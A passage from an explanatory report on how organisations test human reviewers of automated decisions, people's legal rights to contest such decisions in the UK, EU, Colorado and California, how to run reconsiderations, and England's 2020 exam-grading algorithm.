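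High agreement is a problem mainly when nothing else in the record supports it. A team that agrees with 97% of recommendations can defend that rate if its reviewers catch a good share of seeded errors, their reading times fit the length of the files, and their reasons refer to the applicant. It can't defend the rate with signatures alone. The record of each case should include the tool's output and version, what the reviewer opened, their provisional judgement if they made one, the final decision and the reason for it.

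The organisation should set its pass mark before it sees any results. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that in hindsight an organisation can justify almost any arrangement as the best possible one. Suppose an employer decides that reviewers must catch at least 70% of wrongful rejections, and seeds 30 of them. It could adopt these rules, using the 95% interval to allow for chance:

| Result | Response |
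|---|---|
| 26 or more caught | Continue, and test again after any change to the tool or the team |
| 17 to 25 caught | Inconclusive: add a second reader for rejections and seed more errors |
| 16 or fewer caught | Stop using the tool for rejections and review those candidates without it |
| Hit rate no higher than false-alarm rate | Stop, even if the override rate looks healthy |
| An urgent test alert reaches nobody in time | Switch to a staffed backup the same day |

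The pass mark should depend on how much harm a missed error could do to someone. A safeguarding service might reasonably require reviewers to catch 95% of errors, but a test with only 30 errors is too small to establish that rate. The service would need a larger test and, in the meantime, a second person to check dismissed alerts.

An organisation can stop using the tool only if it has another way to make decisions. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance on a manual or partly manual process and on how long it can run while the developer fixes the tool. It also expects organisations to have a way to re-review decisions if one reviewer is at fault. An employer that fails its test should reopen the rejections made since the last test it passed, starting with any that can still be reversed. The university with four readers couldn't read all 6,000 applications in ten days without the tool, so before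 launch it would have to arrange extra readers or a later decision date.

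## Reviewing a decision when the person challenges it

An organisation can reopen past decisions itself if it learns that its reviewers are missing errors. Otherwise, a decision is usually reviewed again only if the person concerned asks. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another chapter of its draft guidance, distinguishes "human involvement" from "human intervention". Human involvement happens while the organisation is making a decision, and determines whether that decision is solely automated. Human intervention happens after a solely automated decision, when the person affected asks for it. Spot checks do not count as intervention, because the person did not ask for them. UK law has relied more on human intervention since it relaxed its ban on solely automated decisions.

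### What people can ask for in the UK and the EU

After a significant, solely automated decision, article 22C of the UK GDPR entitles a person to:

- information about the decision;
- a chance to respond to it;
- human intervention; and
- a way to contest it.

The information has to be about that person's case, so a link to the privacy notice is not enough. In the ICO's example, an applicant refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. A rejected job candidate would need to know which answers the tool scored and what counted against them. The organisation should tell the person the result and how to challenge it at the same time. People often use the other three rights together, so one procedure can cover all of them.

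Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that these rights apply only to decisions made since 5 February 2026. Ministers can add further safeguards under article 22D of the UK GDPR.

In the EU, article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision. It does not mention a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that one of the GDPR's recitals does, but recitals are not binding. In February 2025 the Court of Justice largely settled whether people have this right, in the case of a woman denied a phone contract because an algorithm had rated her as financially unreliable. The credit company refused to explain, partly on grounds of trade secrecy. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a European consumer organisation,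 reports that the court required the company to explain intelligibly the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her.

Article 22(3) covers automated decisions that rest on consent or a contract. If a national law authorises the decision instead, that law has to provide the safeguards. Ireland's data protection regulator says only that these safeguards "may include" human intervention (*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*).

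### When a person formally made the decision

Neither article helps a person unless the decision about them was solely automated. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) points out this limit in the EU rule. A candidate can demand a review if nobody opened their file, but not if a recruiter read it before following the ranking, even if the ranking was wrong and the recruiter should have noticed. Candidates can't tell which happened, and an employer that mislabels its tool as decision support will probably not tell them they have any rights. The simplest remedy is to offer the same review to everyone the organisation rejects with the help of a tool.

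People in the UK and the EU can also ask for a copy of their personal data, normally including any score, and have factual errors corrected. Making these requests may reveal a mistake, but it does not require an employer to reconsider the rejection.

The AI Act partly fills this gap. Under *Article 86* (European Commission), a person can ask the deployer to explain the tool's role and the main elements of a decision taken "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system. The decision need not be solely automated, but it must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article gives no right to have the decision reconsidered. BEUC wants people to be able to use the explanation in a complaint to the authority that enforces the Act.

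It is also unclear whether anyone can use article 86 yet. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, but according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules that classify listed tools as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, a deployer can argue that its tool is not legally high-risk.

Colorado has replaced the AI law that it postponed in 2025. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to provide information, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). The person can then ask for human review "to the extent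 commercially reasonable". The law covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, so a job candidate keeps these rights even if a recruiter signs off on the decision.

The Colorado law has a different gap. CFO Dive reports that it excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person, without producing a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result. A candidate could therefore lose an interview because a summary left out their best job, and have no right to a review.

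California's privacy rules do not help the person challenging a decision if someone capable took a real part in making it. Even if nobody did, the exceptions for hiring and admissions described earlier may leave applicants unable to opt out or to appeal to a human reviewer.

| Rule | Rejected job candidate | Refused university applicant | Family under investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, article 22C | Review if nobody properly considered the candidate | None if staff read the file and decided | None if a social worker decided; separate rules for the police |
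| EU, article 22(3) | Review if the decision was solely automated and lawful under a contract or consent | The same | Usually none |
| EU, AI Act article 86 | Explanation, even if a recruiter decided | Explanation, even if staff decided | Doubtful, because the list doesn't clearly cover these scores |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Review, even if a recruiter decided | Probably the same | Doubtful |
| California, from 2027 | Explanation, but perhaps no appeal | The same, at a large for-profit college | Not covered |

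An applicant refused by a university in England can usually challenge the decision only through the university's own complaints process, because the independent adjudicator for student complaints does not deal with admissions.

A family has a harder time challenging a decision to investigate it, because the investigation may be over before anyone hears the challenge. The family may also not learn exactly what prompted the investigation, since a council can withhold social work records if disclosing them is likely to cause serious harm. In England, the family can complain to the council and then to an ombudsman. In the US, federal law makes some child-protection funding conditional on states letting people appeal an official finding of abuse or neglect, but this requirement does not cover the decision to investigate.

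### How to reconsider a decision

A proper reconsideration has six steps, some of which go beyond what the law requires.

1. Choose a reviewer who took no part in the first decision and does not report to the person who made it. The ICO's draft has no such rule, presumably because a solely automated decision has no first human decision-maker. Nor do the four conditions for a meaningful review in Colorado, as Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* lists them.
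2. Give the reviewer the original material and the data the tool used. If the software misread a transcript, the error is visible only to someone who has both.
3. Ask the person what is wrong or missing, and consider any new evidence. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* notes that employers there need not correct opinions, predictions or scores. A candidate can therefore have a wrong graduation date corrected, but has to use the review to dispute a low score for "resilience".
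4. Let the reviewer change the result, and make sure there is something to change it to, such as an interview slot or a spare place on the course.
5. Reply with reasons that answer the person's points, and keep a record of how the reviewer reached the decision.
6. Set a deadline that leaves time for a remedy. In the UK, the organisation must respond without undue delay and within one month, or up to three if the request is complex. An employer can fill a vacancy in less time than that, so it may have to promise successful challengers an interview for the next one.

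### Whether the second reviewer should see the first decision

A reviewer who knows the first result may stay close to it, for the same reason that readers stay close to a tool's score. In a 1979 study of exam re-marking, Roger Murphy found that second examiners' marks were closer to the original marks when these were still visible on the scripts.

Even an irrelevant number can have this effect. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of 3 gave about five months on average, and those who rolled 9 gave about eight. A prison term is a number, so the effect on a yes-or-no decision may be different.

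Experts can also change a conclusion to fit what they hear about a case. In a small experiment that Dror and colleagues published in 2006, five fingerprint examiners each saw a pair of prints that they had declared a match years earlier. The researchers told them the pair came from a well-known mistaken identification. Four of the five no longer called it a match.

Hiding the first decision from the reviewer also has a drawback. If two competent readers agree on only 70% of applications, a fresh reading will reverse some reasonable rejections, and only applicants who complained will benefit. Exam boards in England avoid this by showing reviewers the original marking and letting them change a mark only to correct a marking error. That approach suits an exam with a mark scheme better than a holistic judgement about a person.

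As a compromise, the reviewer could read the file and any new evidence and record a provisional view before seeing the first decision and the score. They would then have to explain any difference. The reviewer will still guess that a challenged file was a rejection unless the office mixes in some unchallenged files, including successful ones.

### Three errors corrected and 97 left standing

Reviewing decisions only on request takes much less time than reviewing every decision, mainly because most people never complain. The university with four readers could reject 4,800 applicants on their scores alone. If 5% of them objected and each reconsideration took half an hour, the readers would need five working days, compared with 40 to read all 4,800 files properly.

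Suppose an organisation rejects 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. If 5% of those wrongly rejected complain, and 60% of their complaints succeed, the number of errors corrected is:

100 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 3

The other 97 errors stand. The table shows how the number corrected changes with the complaint and success rates.

| Share of wrongly rejected people who complain | 60% of complaints succeed | All complaints succeed |
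|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 5 |
| 20% | 12 | 20 |
| 50% | 30 | 50 |

A perfect reviewer would correct only two more errors, while raising the complaint rate to 20% would lead to nine more corrections. An organisation with few complaints would therefore gain more from making it easier to complain, with a clear notice and a short form, than from improving its reviewers.

The success rate of complaints can also mislead. If 5% of the 900 people rightly rejected also complain, and all 45 of their complaints fail, only 3 of the 50 complaints succeed. The organisation could then report that it upheld 94% of challenged decisions, although one rejection in ten was wrong.

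Employers do not appear to publish how many rejected candidates ask for a review, or how many of those requests succeed. The closest figures come from other kinds of decision, most of them made by people.

| Decision | Share challenged | Share of challenges that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| GCSE, AS and A-level grades in England, in a typical recent year | About 5% | About a fifth |
| Personal Independence Payment, a UK disability benefit, 2013 to 2021 | About 9%, at a tribunal | More than half |
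| Refusals to authorise treatment under Medicare Advantage, a US health insurance programme, 2023 | 12% | 82%, at least in part |

The first two rows count challenges as a share of all decisions, including welcome ones, so the share of disappointed people who objected was higher than they show. The insurance figures, from the health research organisation KFF, count challenges as a share of refusals only. In all three cases, most people who could have objected did not. About one in five of the appeals over school places in England that reach a panel succeed.

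People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the high success rates do not prove that most refusals were wrong. People who do not appeal have not necessarily accepted the decision. They may not know that a tool scored them, or may already be applying elsewhere.

Regulators offer limited help to people whose challenge fails. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that the regulator was threatened with legal action in June over claims that it was ignoring thousands of complaints. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and the General Assembly's summary of the bill says it creates no new right for individuals to sue. People may do better as a group. The case that led to Uber's fine, for example, began with a complaint on behalf of many drivers.

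A successful challenge is most useful when the organisation checks whether the same problem affected other people. The ICO advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers change challenged decisions, since frequent changes may indicate a fault in the system. For example, one of the three successful complaints might show that the tool misreads foreign grades. If a search then finds 30 more people it wrongly rejected for that reason, the organisation can correct 33 errors instead of three.

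### England's exam grades in 2020

In summer 2020, England tried to rely on appeals to correct an algorithm's mistakes and abandoned the plan within days. After the government cancelled exams because of Covid-19, teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. A model from Ofqual, the exams regulator, then assigned most grades by combining the ranking with the school's past results. About 39% of the A-level grades released on 13 August, some 280,000, were lower than teachers had estimated.

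Pupils could not appeal against these grades themselves. Their school had to appeal for them, mainly on the grounds that someone had used the wrong data or that the school's past results were a poor guide to that year's pupils. Two days before results day, ministers promised that mock exam results could also support an appeal. Ofqual published the rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them the same day. Universities were already using the new grades to confirm places.

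A better form would not have solved the problem, because the grade depended heavily on how earlier pupils at the school had done and there was no exam script to re-mark. A strong pupil at a school with weak past results could show that the method was unfair to them, but not that anyone had misjudged their work.

According to an ICO statement that week, Ofqual also maintained that the process involved no automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board staff took part. A pupil who wanted to use the GDPR's right to human intervention would first have had to disprove this claim.

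On 17 August the government gave every pupil the teachers' estimate or the model's grade, whichever was higher. This helped pupils whether or not they had complained, but it meant the government accepted some estimates that were too generous. The share of A-level grades at A or A* rose to about 38%, from about a quarter the year before. Some pupils whose new grades met their offers had to wait a year for a place because the course was already full.
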